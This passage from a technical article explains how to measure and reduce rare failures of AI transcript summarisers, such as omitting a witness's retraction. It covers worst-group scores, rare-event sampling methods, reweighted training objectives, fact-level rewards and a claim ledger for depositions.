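| Average harm in the worst 1% of transcripts | 5.9 | 40.2 |
| All of five runs report the retraction, if the same transcripts always fail | 90% | 20% |
| All of five runs report the retraction, if every transcript carries the same risk | 59% | 0.03% |

Retractions are the worst group for both models, so the second row is also the worst-group score. That score becomes unreliable when a test has many small groups. If a summariser fails 10% of the time in each of 20 groups, and each group has ten cases, there is a 77% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 30% or more. A report should therefore name the groups in advance and give an interval for each. *Scoring What Matters* cautions that several separate 95% intervals don't jointly give 95% confidence. For 20 groups, a simple correction replaces 3/n with 6/n, so each group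 needs about 600 cases without a failure to show a rate below 1%.

The fourth row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a loss weighted by severity, which is the average loss over the worst fraction of transcripts. Developers can also use it as a training objective. In 10,000 transcripts, model A misses 10 retractions, each with a loss of 50, and makes 396 ordinary misses, each with a loss of 1. The average loss over its worst 100 transcripts is (10 × 50 + 90 × 1) / 100, or 5.9. Model B's worst 100 include 80 missed retractions and average 40.2. This difference depends on the fraction chosen. Over the worst 0.1%, both models average 50, because each misses at least ten retractions. If the test contains extra rare cases, the calculation has to weight each case by the number of real ones it represents.

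The last two rows matter when people rely on several summaries of the same transcript, as when the software writes a new one each time somebody opens the file. If c of n runs on a transcript succeed, the tester can get an unbiased estimate of the chance that k new runs all succeed by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With one omission in ten runs and k at 5, the estimate is 50%, because half of the possible sets of five leave out the failed run. The tester then averages these estimates over transcripts.

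### Why direct sampling fails for very rare outputs

Running the summariser repeatedly on one transcript works well until the omission becomes very rare. If it omits a retraction with probability p, measuring p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p runs. That is 33,000 runs for the earlier example of three omissions in 1,000, and 10 million for a rate of one in 100,000. At that lower rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no omissions 99% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* points out that a result of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. An exact confidence interval still gives an upper limit, but its lower limit is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this drawback from its own tests.

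A single run can be badly misleading about rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. An office that uses greedy decoding largely avoids this problem, since the summariser should write the same summary every time.

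### Importance sampling with a small example

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model that fails more often, then gives each failure a lower weight. If p(y) is the probability of summary y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the second, called the proposal, then

estimated failure rate = average of [p(y)/q(y) if y is a failure, otherwise 0]

Suppose that a summariser can omit a retraction either by stopping after the identification or by changing the subject, each with a probability of 0.0005. The true omission rate is then 0.001. A proposal that does each a quarter of the time gives every omission a weight of 0.0005/0.25, or 0.002. If 50 of 100 runs omit the retraction, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

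The proposal has to cover every important way of failing. Suppose it stops after the identification half the time but changes the subject only once in 100,000 runs. Almost every batch of 100 runs will then give an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true rate. About one batch in 1,000 will include a change of subject, which has a weight of 50, and the estimate will jump to about 0.5. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low, and the batch alone doesn't show this.

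Long texts make good proposals harder to find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weight of a summary is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 300-token summary changes by a factor of about 20.

### Multilevel splitting and weighted ensembles

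Multilevel splitting uses only the original model and reaches the rare event in stages. Suppose that 10% of summaries state the identification without qualification. Of these, 10% move to another topic before mentioning the retraction, and 10% of those end without returning to it. The tester starts 1,000 summaries and saves the 100 that reach the first stage. From copies of these, the tester generates 1,000 continuations, saves the 100 that reach the second stage, and repeats the process once more. If 100 of the last 1,000 omit the retraction, then

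estimated omission rate = 100/1,000 × 100/1,000 × 100/1,000 = 0.001

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) uses this product of stage fractions to estimate rare failures in networks. If the runs were independent, the standard error here would be about 16% of the estimate. Using the same 3,000 runs to generate complete summaries would produce about three omissions and a standard error of 58%. In practice, the advantage is smaller because copies share their opening text and so aren't independent. Adaptive versions choose the stages during the run, for instance by always keeping the 10% of outputs that have come closest to failure.

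A weighted ensemble also copies partial outputs that look likely to fail, but it keeps some of the others. Suppose 100 partial summaries each start with a weight of 0.01, and five of them look likely to omit the retraction. The tester replaces these five with 50 copies weighted 0.001 each, and keeps 50 of the other 95 with their weights raised to 0.019 each, so each group's total weight stays the same. If 10 of the 50 copies and none of the other summaries omit the retraction, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

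Both methods need a score that measures progress towards the failure. Omissions are hard to score this way, because a summary that has not yet mentioned the retraction may still do so in its last sentence. A team that can see the model's token probabilities may do better to add up the probabilities of skipping the retraction at the few points where it could appear.

### What the methods have achieved on language models

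*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* started this line of work in 2024 with very small models. It estimated how often random strings of tokens would make a particular token the model's top prediction. It first used about 4 billion samples for each kind of random input to establish the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat direct sampling.

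Extrapolation was still worth studying because importance sampling has to find an actual example of the failure. If a model scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash, finding an example could be infeasible even though the failure's probability is easy to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied adaptive multilevel splitting on the activations to the same benchmark. They also replaced the 2024 score, which gives a penalty of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinity for an estimate of zero. Their scoring rule is proper, like log loss, but its penalty stays finite at zero, and the user can choose how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

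The ranking of the methods depended on that choice. When both kinds of error counted about equally, splitting beat the best older method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu tested only models with one to four layers and single-token outputs, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates. In both studies the randomness comes from the input, so neither measures how often a model's output varies on a fixed transcript.

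Other work from 2026 does start from a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model whose activations they had adjusted so that it refused less often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues instead adjusted the model's weights. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

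Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at some point, writes a new ending, and tends to accept the change if the text becomes harder to read. It then reweights the results. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, it reached text orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did. For the rarest text, doubling the length of the run sometimes changed an estimate by nearly its full size. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs a score that rises gradually, as readability does, so a yes-or-no record of whether a summary omits a fact isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tried the method on token events rarer than about one in 100,000 and got no examples.

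*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) grouped partial outputs by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later. On one story prompt with a toxic-output rate of about 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

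These figures are less precise than they look. The reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories among a million, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. The best version's estimates also varied between runs by more than the rate being measured. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues varied more than direct sampling would have with the same budget, which suggests that its advantage depends on the task.

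With weighted ensembles, a tester can reuse old samples after widening the definition of a failure, because every output comes from the original model. This would suit an office whose list of decisive facts changes. When Liu and colleagues reused samples this way on another prompt, the versions guided by activations stayed within about 3% of the reference rates for the wider definitions, while the two proposal-based methods were off by as much as 58% and 61%.

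### More runs or more transcripts

None of these experiments measured omissions from summaries, and most summarisation teams would learn more from testing additional transcripts than from repeating tests on the same ones. Suppose a summariser omits the retraction half the time on 20% of transcripts and never on the rest, so its overall omission rate is 10%. Testing 30 transcripts ten times each estimates that rate with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Knowing the exact omission rate for each of those 30 would only reduce the error to 3.7 points, because another 30 could include more or fewer of the difficult transcripts. Testing 300 transcripts once each takes the same number of runs and reduces the error to 1.7 points.

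Small changes to an input can affect whether a model fails far more than random sampling on a single input does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. Likewise, a very precise estimate of the failure rate on one deposition may be little help in predicting the rate on the next.

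Whether a tiny probability is worth measuring also depends on scale. Suppose an office handles 100 transcripts with retractions a year, and its summariser omits each retraction with a probability of one in 100,000. The office can expect one omission in 1,000 years, so it doesn't need to know the probability that precisely. About 3,000 clean runs on a transcript would put its omission rate below 0.1%, and the money for a more precise estimate would be better spent on finding real retractions.

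The specialised methods are worth using when a fixed input is very important and the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure by direct sampling. An example is a service that writes a new summary of the same drug leaflet or emergency notice for each of millions of readers. At a failure rate of one in a million, 2.5 billion summaries a day would include about 2,500 failures. Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, and a team using them should first check their estimates on failures common enough to measure by direct sampling.

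## Changing the training objective to give rare cases more weight

Once a test shows that a summariser omits retractions, the developer can give those cases more weight in training. The simplest way to identify them is to label them. Other methods avoid labelling by automatically giving more weight to cases with high loss, but they tend to pick the wrong cases because a missed retraction barely raises the loss on a whole summary.

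### More examples, or larger weights for labelled cases

If someone has labelled the transcripts that contain a retraction, the developer can give each of them a weight w and train on a weighted average:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Training works in small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A weight makes the step longer:

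new parameters = old parameters − step size × wᵢ × gradient of lossᵢ

If 1% of transcripts contain a retraction, giving each of those transcripts a weight of 10 raises their share of the total weight from 1% to 10/(10 + 99), or 9.2%. A weight of 99 raises it to half.

Showing the model each retraction ten times as often has the same effect on average as giving it a weight of 10, but it may work better in small models. When retractions appear more often, ordinary updates have less time between them to undo what the model has learned, which was the problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments. New examples are better than either method, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few transcripts mostly learns those transcripts. The planted retractions described earlier can serve as new examples, as long as no deposition appears in both the training and test sets.

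Large weights also make training noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight of each transcript. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a retraction, the effective sample size is about 597 when those 10 have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, but about 40 when they have a weight of 99. At a weight of 99, the 10 transcripts carry half of the total weight, so the model also learns their accidental features.

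Weighting can also make the model report retractions that never happened. If the model can recognise a retraction, weighting doesn't change the ideal answer, which is to report it. But if the model can't distinguish the transcripts that contain one, the ideal probability of starting the retraction clause rises from 1% to 9.2% with a weight of 10, and to 50% with a weight of 99. At higher weights, greedy decoding would add a retraction to every summary. The training set therefore needs matched transcripts in which the witness retracts nothing.

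A weight on the whole document is also imprecise, because it applies equally to all 300 tokens of the summary. If someone has marked the 20 or so tokens that report the retraction, the developer can instead raise the weight of only those tokens.

### Focal loss and word rarity

Focal loss needs no labels. It came from object detection in images, where most examples are easy, and it multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model's probability for the correct answer, p, approaches 1:

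focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Focal loss multiplies each token's log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary log loss. When γ is 2, the factor is 0.01 for a token at 90% and 0.90 for a token at 5%. In one update, the gradient on the 5% token's logit is then about 390 times as large as the gradient on the 90% token's, compared with 9.5 times under ordinary log loss.

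Suppose that the token opening the retraction clause has a probability of 5% and the other 299 tokens in the summary have 90% each. The retraction token then accounts for 9% of the summary's log loss and 90% of its focal loss. Real summaries also contain other improbable tokens, for example where the writer chose one of several synonyms. If ten other tokens have a probability of 5%, the retraction token's share of the focal loss falls to 9%. Focal loss emphasizes every token that the model predicts poorly, and many of these reflect only the choice of wording.

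Focal loss also distorts probabilities. If a retraction follows in 1% of cases and the model can't tell which, it minimises focal loss with γ = 2 by giving a retraction a probability of about 15%. In a choice between two options, though, this distortion never moves a probability past 50%, so it would not by itself change a summary produced by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option.

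A different approach is to weight tokens by how rare they are. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, multiply the number of times a token occurs in its own text by a measure of how few other texts contain it:

rarity = ln[(1 + N) / (1 + n)] + 1

N is the number of recent training texts and n is the number that contain the token. With N at 128, a word that appears in every text has a rarity of 1, and a name that appears in only one has a rarity of 5.2. This weighting would put the emphasis in the wrong place for the deposition. The rare fact, "but later said she could not be sure it was him", consists entirely of common words, so it would get little weight, while a surname repeated throughout the summary would get a great deal.

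Li and colleagues designed the method to stop models from reciting their training text, and it shortened the longest memorised passages by 14% on average when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. They also tested it on news summaries, where overlap with the reference summaries stayed within half a point of ordinary training, but they didn't measure omissions.

### The worst cases and the worst group

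Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average over all cases with the average over the worst fraction α. Developers usually compute it as

CVaR = minimum over c of { c + (1/α) × mean of max(loss − c, 0) }

The best c is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest. An update step gives every case above c a weight of 1/α and every other case a weight of zero. In a batch of 100 transcripts with α at 10%, the ten with the highest losses get a weight of 10 each, and the other 90 have no influence on that step. The weights depend only on the losses, so no one has to label the cases.

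Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does need labels. It trains the model to do well on whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss:

minimise over models: maximum over q of Σ q_g × L_g

L_g is the average loss on group g, and the q's are group weights that add up to one. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by exp(s × L_g), where s sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so they still add up to one. It then updates the model on the weighted loss.

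Suppose the loss is the share of summaries that omit a decisive fact. Model B, from the earlier comparison, has a loss of 0.80 on transcripts with a retraction and 0.03 on the rest. If both groups start with a weight of 50% and s is 1, the first step raises the retraction group's weight to 68% and the second to 82%. That weight would keep rising until the model improved on retractions.

The two objectives also rank finished models differently. A developer who selects by worst-group performance would choose model A over model B, although model A's average performance is 0.29 percentage points lower.

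### Topic CVaR and the need for a baseline

An early attempt to apply these ideas to language models shows why the choice of cases and the choice of loss both matter. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained small models on 500,000 sentences from reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The models had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding news until it made up 90% of the training text raised this to 43, although the training text still included the same 500,000 review sentences.

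Applying CVaR to individual sentences gave worse results. CVaR allows the worst-case mixture to contain any sentence up to 1/α times as often as the training text does. Suppose the training text consists of a news sentence with a probability of 80%, a review sentence with 19%, and a garbled sentence with 1%. If α is 1% or less, the worst-case mixture can consist entirely of any one of them. The model can then minimise its highest loss only by giving all three the same probability, which raises the garbled sentence from 1% to 33%. In the actual experiment, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 when α was 20%.

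Oren and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary. Training could raise the weight of a whole topic but not of single sentences within it, so garbled sentences could gain weight only when their whole topic did.

Raw log loss is still the wrong way to compare topics, because some are harder to predict than others. A topic's loss is its entropy plus the model's avoidable error. On reviews, the model trained on the mixture has a perplexity of 43 (3.76 nats per word) when 32 (3.47 nats) is achievable, so its avoidable loss is about 0.30. Suppose its loss on news is 4.20 and the best achievable is 4.15. The extra weight should go to reviews, where avoidable loss is highest, but weighting by raw loss would put it on news, where avoidable loss is only 0.05.

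Topic CVaR subtracts an estimate of each topic's entropy from its loss before comparing topics. The estimate comes from a crude model that predicts each word from the one before. The estimate is usually too high, but this does no harm if the error is about the same for every topic.

Suppose α is 20% and three topics make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the text, with avoidable losses of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. At each update, the algorithm starts with the topic that has the highest avoidable loss and gives it the maximum weight, which is its share of the text divided by α, or 50%. The second topic could have up to 150%, so it gets the remaining 50%, and the third gets nothing. Sentences in the first topic now count five times as much as before, and those in the second 1.7 times. Oren and colleagues kept a small minimum weight for every topic and never set α below 20%, because training became unstable.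 At that limit, a topic that makes up 1% of the text can get at most 5% of the weight.

When the training text was 90% news, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, undoing half of the increase caused by the news. On hotel reviews, which were not in the training text, it lowered perplexity by 4 points. It raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training text contained only reviews and there was nothing to correct.

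The gains didn't reach every review. Compared with ordinary training, Topic CVaR gave more probability to typical remarks about food and service, but less to a sentence about a girlfriend's accident and a ride with the rescue service. This is because it protected a rare topic as a whole while still averaging over the examples within it. The same could happen with a group labelled "transcripts with a retraction". Results could improve for plain retractions and lag behind for vague ones, so a developer may want to label the two separately.

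### Loss truncation pulls the other way

Some developers deliberately remove the examples that CVaR would emphasise. In loss truncation, an example has no influence if its loss is above a cutoff, such as the 80th percentile of recent losses:

truncated loss = loss if loss < cutoff, otherwise 0

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) introduced loss truncation in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* because log loss forces a model to reproduce everything in its references, including their errors. A reference containing a claim that the source doesn't support is hard to predict, so it should have a high loss. They tested the method on summarisation, and people rated its summaries as more factually accurate than those from other methods and about as accurate as the human references.

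Later tests of loss truncation were less favourable. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) fine-tuned the BART model on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They measured the share of outputs containing a name, date, number or similar item that was not in the source. Loss truncation reduced this share from 69% to 43% on summaries of medical reviews, but only from 68% to 59% on one set of news summaries and from 77% to 73% on another.

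The reason is that references with and without unsupported items had similar losses. After one pass through the data, the average loss in the first set of news summaries was 0.134 for references with unsupported items and 0.112 for those without, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Ordinary words dominated each example's loss and diluted the effect of the rare unsupported tokens. When Flores and Cohan looked only at the names, dates and numbers in the medical summaries, the unsupported ones had an average loss of 1.59 and the supported ones 0.33.

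They then based the cutoff on those tokens alone. On the medical summaries, the share of outputs with an unsupported item fell to 21%, but a score for overlap with the references also fell, from 38 to 22. The refined method did worse than the original on both sets of news summaries. Flores and Cohan say that omissions are an equally important problem, but they did not test for them.

CVaR and loss truncation cannot distinguish an error in the reference from a rare truth, because both use only the loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the reference's words. The loss is about 3 nats whether the model gives 5% to "but" because it has learned to ignore retractions or gives 5% to a date that the reference's author made up. Extra training can sometimes separate the two cases, since a model can learn to predict a real retraction from the transcript but can only memorise an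 invented date. With just a few retractions in the training set, however, it may memorise those as well.

Checking reference summaries against their sources can separate rare facts from unsupported items. Flores and Cohan tried this, deleting every reference sentence that contained an unsupported item before training. On one set of news summaries, this cut the share of outputs with unsupported items to 32%. But the check has to use everything the reference's author had. If a witness changed her testimony on an errata sheet and the training input contains only the transcript, the check could delete the one sentence that reports the change.

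### High loss is not high stakes

The main objection to selecting cases by their loss is that missing a retraction barely raises a summary's loss. A miss that adds 3 nats to the total loss of a 300-token summary raises its average loss by only 0.01 nats per token. Suppose the average loss per token also varies between summaries for other reasons, such as an unusual writing style or a garbled transcript, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. That standard deviation is ten times as large as the effect of the miss.

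With α at 10%, CVaR would select an ordinary summary 10% of the time and a summary that misses a retraction 11.9% of the time. Loss truncation at the 80th percentile would discard 20% of the ordinary summaries and 22.9% of those that miss a retraction. The table shows the retraction transcripts' share of the weight, assuming they make up 1% of all transcripts and the model misses every retraction.

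| Method | Weight on transcripts with a retraction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1% |
| Loss truncation, discarding the top 20% | 0.96% |
| CVaR over transcripts, α = 10% | 1.2% |
| Labelled cases, weight of 10 | 9.2% |
| Group DRO on the omission rate, after one step from equal weights | 68% |

The two methods that use only the loss have opposite effects, as expected, but both effects are small. CVaR mostly trains the model on hard text, and the developer may not notice this, because the worst 10% of losses will still improve.

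Applying the same methods to single tokens removes the dilution, and a loss of 3 nats would stand out, but so would every unusual choice of words. Truncation at the token level would be harmful, because it would remove the token that teaches the model to report the retraction.

Group labels partly solve this problem by letting the algorithm average the loss over many retractions, which reduces the noise. Over 1,000 labelled transcripts, the standard error of the average loss is about 0.003 nats, small enough to detect a difference of 0.01. But if the algorithm compares raw log losses, it can still give more weight to the wrong group. Suppose that summaries of ordinary transcripts are less predictable by 0.05 nats per token for harmless reasons. Their loss is then 0.04 higher than the retraction group's, even though the model misses every retraction. With s at 1, group DRO would reduce the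 retraction group's weight from 50% to about 2% in 100 steps. The developer would need a baseline for each group, as in topic CVaR, or a loss that measures the omission directly.

### Rewarding the fact itself

Reinforcement learning can use such a measure, because its reward doesn't have to be a smooth function of the model's probabilities. A fact-level reward subtracts a penalty for each decisive fact that is missing and for each retraction that the summary invents:

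reward = overall quality − Σ (cost of fact f, if missing) − (cost of any false retraction)

In the earlier example of preference tuning, a slight preference for the smoother summary reduced the mention rate from 40% to 8%. If mentioning the fact added 0.5 to the reward, the summary that mentions it would score 0.3 higher than the smoother one, and by the same formula the mention rate would rise to 93%.

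The reward needs a reliable way to check whether a summary omits the decisive fact, and the best general omission checkers still miss most omissions. Planted retractions avoid this problem because the developer knows what each summary should say and can check it with closed questions.

Many training methods generate several summaries of the same transcript and reinforce the better ones. Like raters who compare two samples, these methods can't favor a summary that mentions the retraction if none of them does. If the model mentions it in 8% of summaries, all four summaries in a group of four will omit it 72% of the time. This problem can be avoided by writing pairs of summaries in which one includes the retraction and the other omits it.

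Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of this kind to extract items from patients' messages, not to summarise them. The model had to copy the words of each relevant passage and assign one of eight codes, such as one for a patient taking part in a decision, and often one of 33 finer codes. Each training pair set a correct output beside a copy with one error (a wrong code, an extra item or a deleted item). The pairs with a deleted item are close to what a summariser would need, which is pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they report the retraction.

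They also weighted each message by the rarest code it contained:

weight = 1 / (number of times that code occurs)

So a message whose rarest code occurs 108 times would count about six times as much as one whose rarest code occurs 671 times. They used a smoothed version of this formula and gave extra weight to the tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

The class weights alone helped only a little. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary preference tuning on these pairs gave an average score of 72.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false items. Class weights raised it to 74.7 and token weights to 75.4, both still below the 77.9 that the model had before preference tuning. The largest single improvement, to 78.8, came from a term that stopped training from lowering the probability of correct tokens. Combining all three raised the score to 80.8.

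The share of codes the model found rose from 71.6% to 77.6%, but results for rare codes were uneven. The score for the code for patients taking part in decisions rose from 31 to 59. Another code about as common fell from 78 to 73, and one with only 37 examples fell from 50 to 33. Fodeh and colleagues attribute these losses to training pairs that sharpened the distinction between similar codes too much. A summariser could make a similar mistake and report every hedge as a retraction.

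### Why the effect of weights can fade

Loss weights affect a model most while it still makes errors on its training examples. If the retraction token has a probability of 5%, the gradient on its score has a magnitude of 0.95, or 9.5 with a weight of 10. After many passes through the data, the model may give the token a probability of 99.9%, and the gradient falls to 0.001, or 0.01 with the weight. A model that predicts every training token perfectly has a loss of zero under any set of weights, so the weights do not favour one such model over another.

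Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that importance weights changed what neural networks learned early in training, but the effect diminished as training went on. Penalising large parameters restored some of it. Sagawa and colleagues found the same difficulty with group DRO in 2020. If a network fits all its training data, the loss on its worst group is also close to zero, so group DRO has little left to correct. The networks still did poorly on new examples from rare groups. Combining group DRO with a stronger penalty on large parameters or with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

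This is mainly a concern for fine-tuning. A large model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times and doesn't fit it perfectly. An office that fine-tunes for many passes on a few thousand transcripts may well fit them perfectly, as the medium-sized model did with the artificial language. The developer should therefore decide when to stop training by testing on held-out retractions, not by the average loss.

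Recent results also suggest that reweighting groups alone is often not enough. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applied group DRO to preference tuning, using six groups of similar texts formed by an algorithm. It changed the mix of groups and measured how often each model preferred the right answer. On the worst group, a model with half a billion parameters reached 76.2% accuracy with ordinary tuning and 76.8% with group weights. A model with a billion parameters reached 83.4% with either method. Adding protection against reworded prompts and unreliable preferences raised the smaller model's accuracy to 81.7%. The experiment doesn't show whether group weights helped so little because their effect faded or because the groups were uninformative.

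The size of the smallest group limits how much any weighting can help. For a simplified kind of model, Jian and Yang prove a bound on the error in the learned parameters. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving it takes 16 times as many of those examples. The bound may be pessimistic, but it is another reason to collect new retractions before tuning the weights on old ones.

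### Reinforcement learning aimed at rare failures

The most encouraging results for group DRO come from mathematics. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them and gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. It uses the average because a total would favour common groups. On one benchmark, the success rate on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the paper's version.

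Performance on the other problems did not fall. In the main experiments, on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A second method, which weighted all problems equally but gave the model more attempts at those where its results varied most, did about as well. The comparison used the best checkpoint from each run, which may inflate all the figures.

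This approach suits mathematics because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a high failure rate in a group means the model often makes the errors that training is meant to fix. If Panaganti and colleagues' grouping were applied to summaries with an ordinary quality score, it would put a fluent summary that omits the retraction among the easy cases, whereas a reward that checks for individual facts would put it among the hard ones.

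CVaR in reinforcement learning usually targets a different kind of rarity. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, maximise

average over prompts of CVaR of the reward, where CVaR = maximum over c of { c − (1/α) × mean of max(c − reward, 0) }

The inner part covers the worst fraction of the model's answers to a single prompt, and the outer part is an ordinary average over prompts. This would help with a summariser that omits a retraction in three of 1,000 runs on the same transcript. It would not give extra weight to transcripts that contain a retraction, which would still count for 1% of the total.

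Earlier methods fixed α during training. Liu and colleagues trained one model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose how cautious it is. They tested it on writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic text and avoiding harmful answers. Each cell in the table gives two average scores, first over the worst 20% of answers and then over the worst 80%. The second is close to the overall average. Higher scores are better.

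| Task | Trained for the worst 10% | Trained for the worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 8.54 / 9.19 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.90 |
| Toxic text | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

Training for the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers on all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is well within the variation between training runs. The model had 70 million parameters and other models scored its answers, so these results are weak evidence of how much the near-average score of a large summariser would fall.

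When failures are rare, ordinary reinforcement learning also runs out of examples to learn from. It lowers the probability of a bad summary directly only when the model happens to write one. If a failure has a probability of one in 1,000 and each step uses 100 samples, about 90% of steps contain no failure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce the failures, much as importance sampling does when measuring them. Its target is

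probability of y ∝ p(y) × exp(−b × reward of y)

where p(y) is the first model's probability for output y. With b at 1, a failure that has a probability of 0.1% and a reward 7 points below normal would make up about 52% of the samples. The first model then trains on

loss = ordinary reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of log p(y) over these samples

and minimising the second term makes the failures less likely.

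Each step of Zhao and colleagues' method takes about twice as much computing time, so they gave it half as many updates as the methods they compared it with. In a small test with two-word outputs, where they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word, ordinary methods soon stopped lowering that probability, while theirs reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. Their method also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs for a 135-million-parameter model writing at most 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model writing at most 100. The advantage depends on training for long enough, because ordinary training with twice as many updates did better while the models were still improving quickly.

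Omissions would be harder to penalize than offensive words. A summary that leaves out a retraction may be correct in every sentence, and lowering the probability of the whole summary also lowers the probability of those sentences. A developer could apply the penalty only at the point where the summary should have mentioned the retraction.

### How much average performance to give up

The effect on ordinary transcripts varies by method. Topic CVaR raised perplexity by about 2 points when there was nothing to correct, while group DRO caused no loss of performance in mathematics. Of these studies, only those on loss truncation and on weighting by word rarity trained models to write summaries, and neither counted omissions. A developer therefore has to test their own summariser to measure the trade-off between keeping rare facts and summarising ordinary transcripts well.

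Suppose, as before, that 1% of transcripts contain a retraction and that missing one does 50 times as much harm as failing on an ordinary transcript. Training that raises the success rate on retractions by 30 percentage points then prevents 0.01 × 0.30 × 50, or 0.15 units of harm per transcript. If it also lowers the success rate on ordinary transcripts by 2 points, it adds 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02 units, so the change is clearly worthwhile. If a missed retraction did only five times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the same training would prevent 0.015 units and add about 0.02, and the office would be better off with the original model.

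## Producing a summary with a check on what it leaves out

Most offices buy a summariser they can't retrain, but they control what it receives and what happens to its output. Before the summariser runs, they can have a model list the claims in the testimony and note which ones the witness later changed. Afterwards, software can search the transcript for important passages missing from the summary. Some methods of choosing those passages carry a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee can hold across all transcripts on average even if the method fails on every transcript that contains a retraction.

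### A ledger of claims for the deposition

A claim ledger records what the witness said, where she said it, and whether she later changed it. Her identification and her withdrawal of it each need a separate entry.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | He is the man she saw leaving the building | She can't be sure that it was him |
| Pages | 42, 58 | 211 |
| Quotation | "That's him" | "Thinking about it now, I couldn't swear to that" |
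| Link | Weakened by entry 2 | Weakens entry 1 |
| Status | Qualified | Current |

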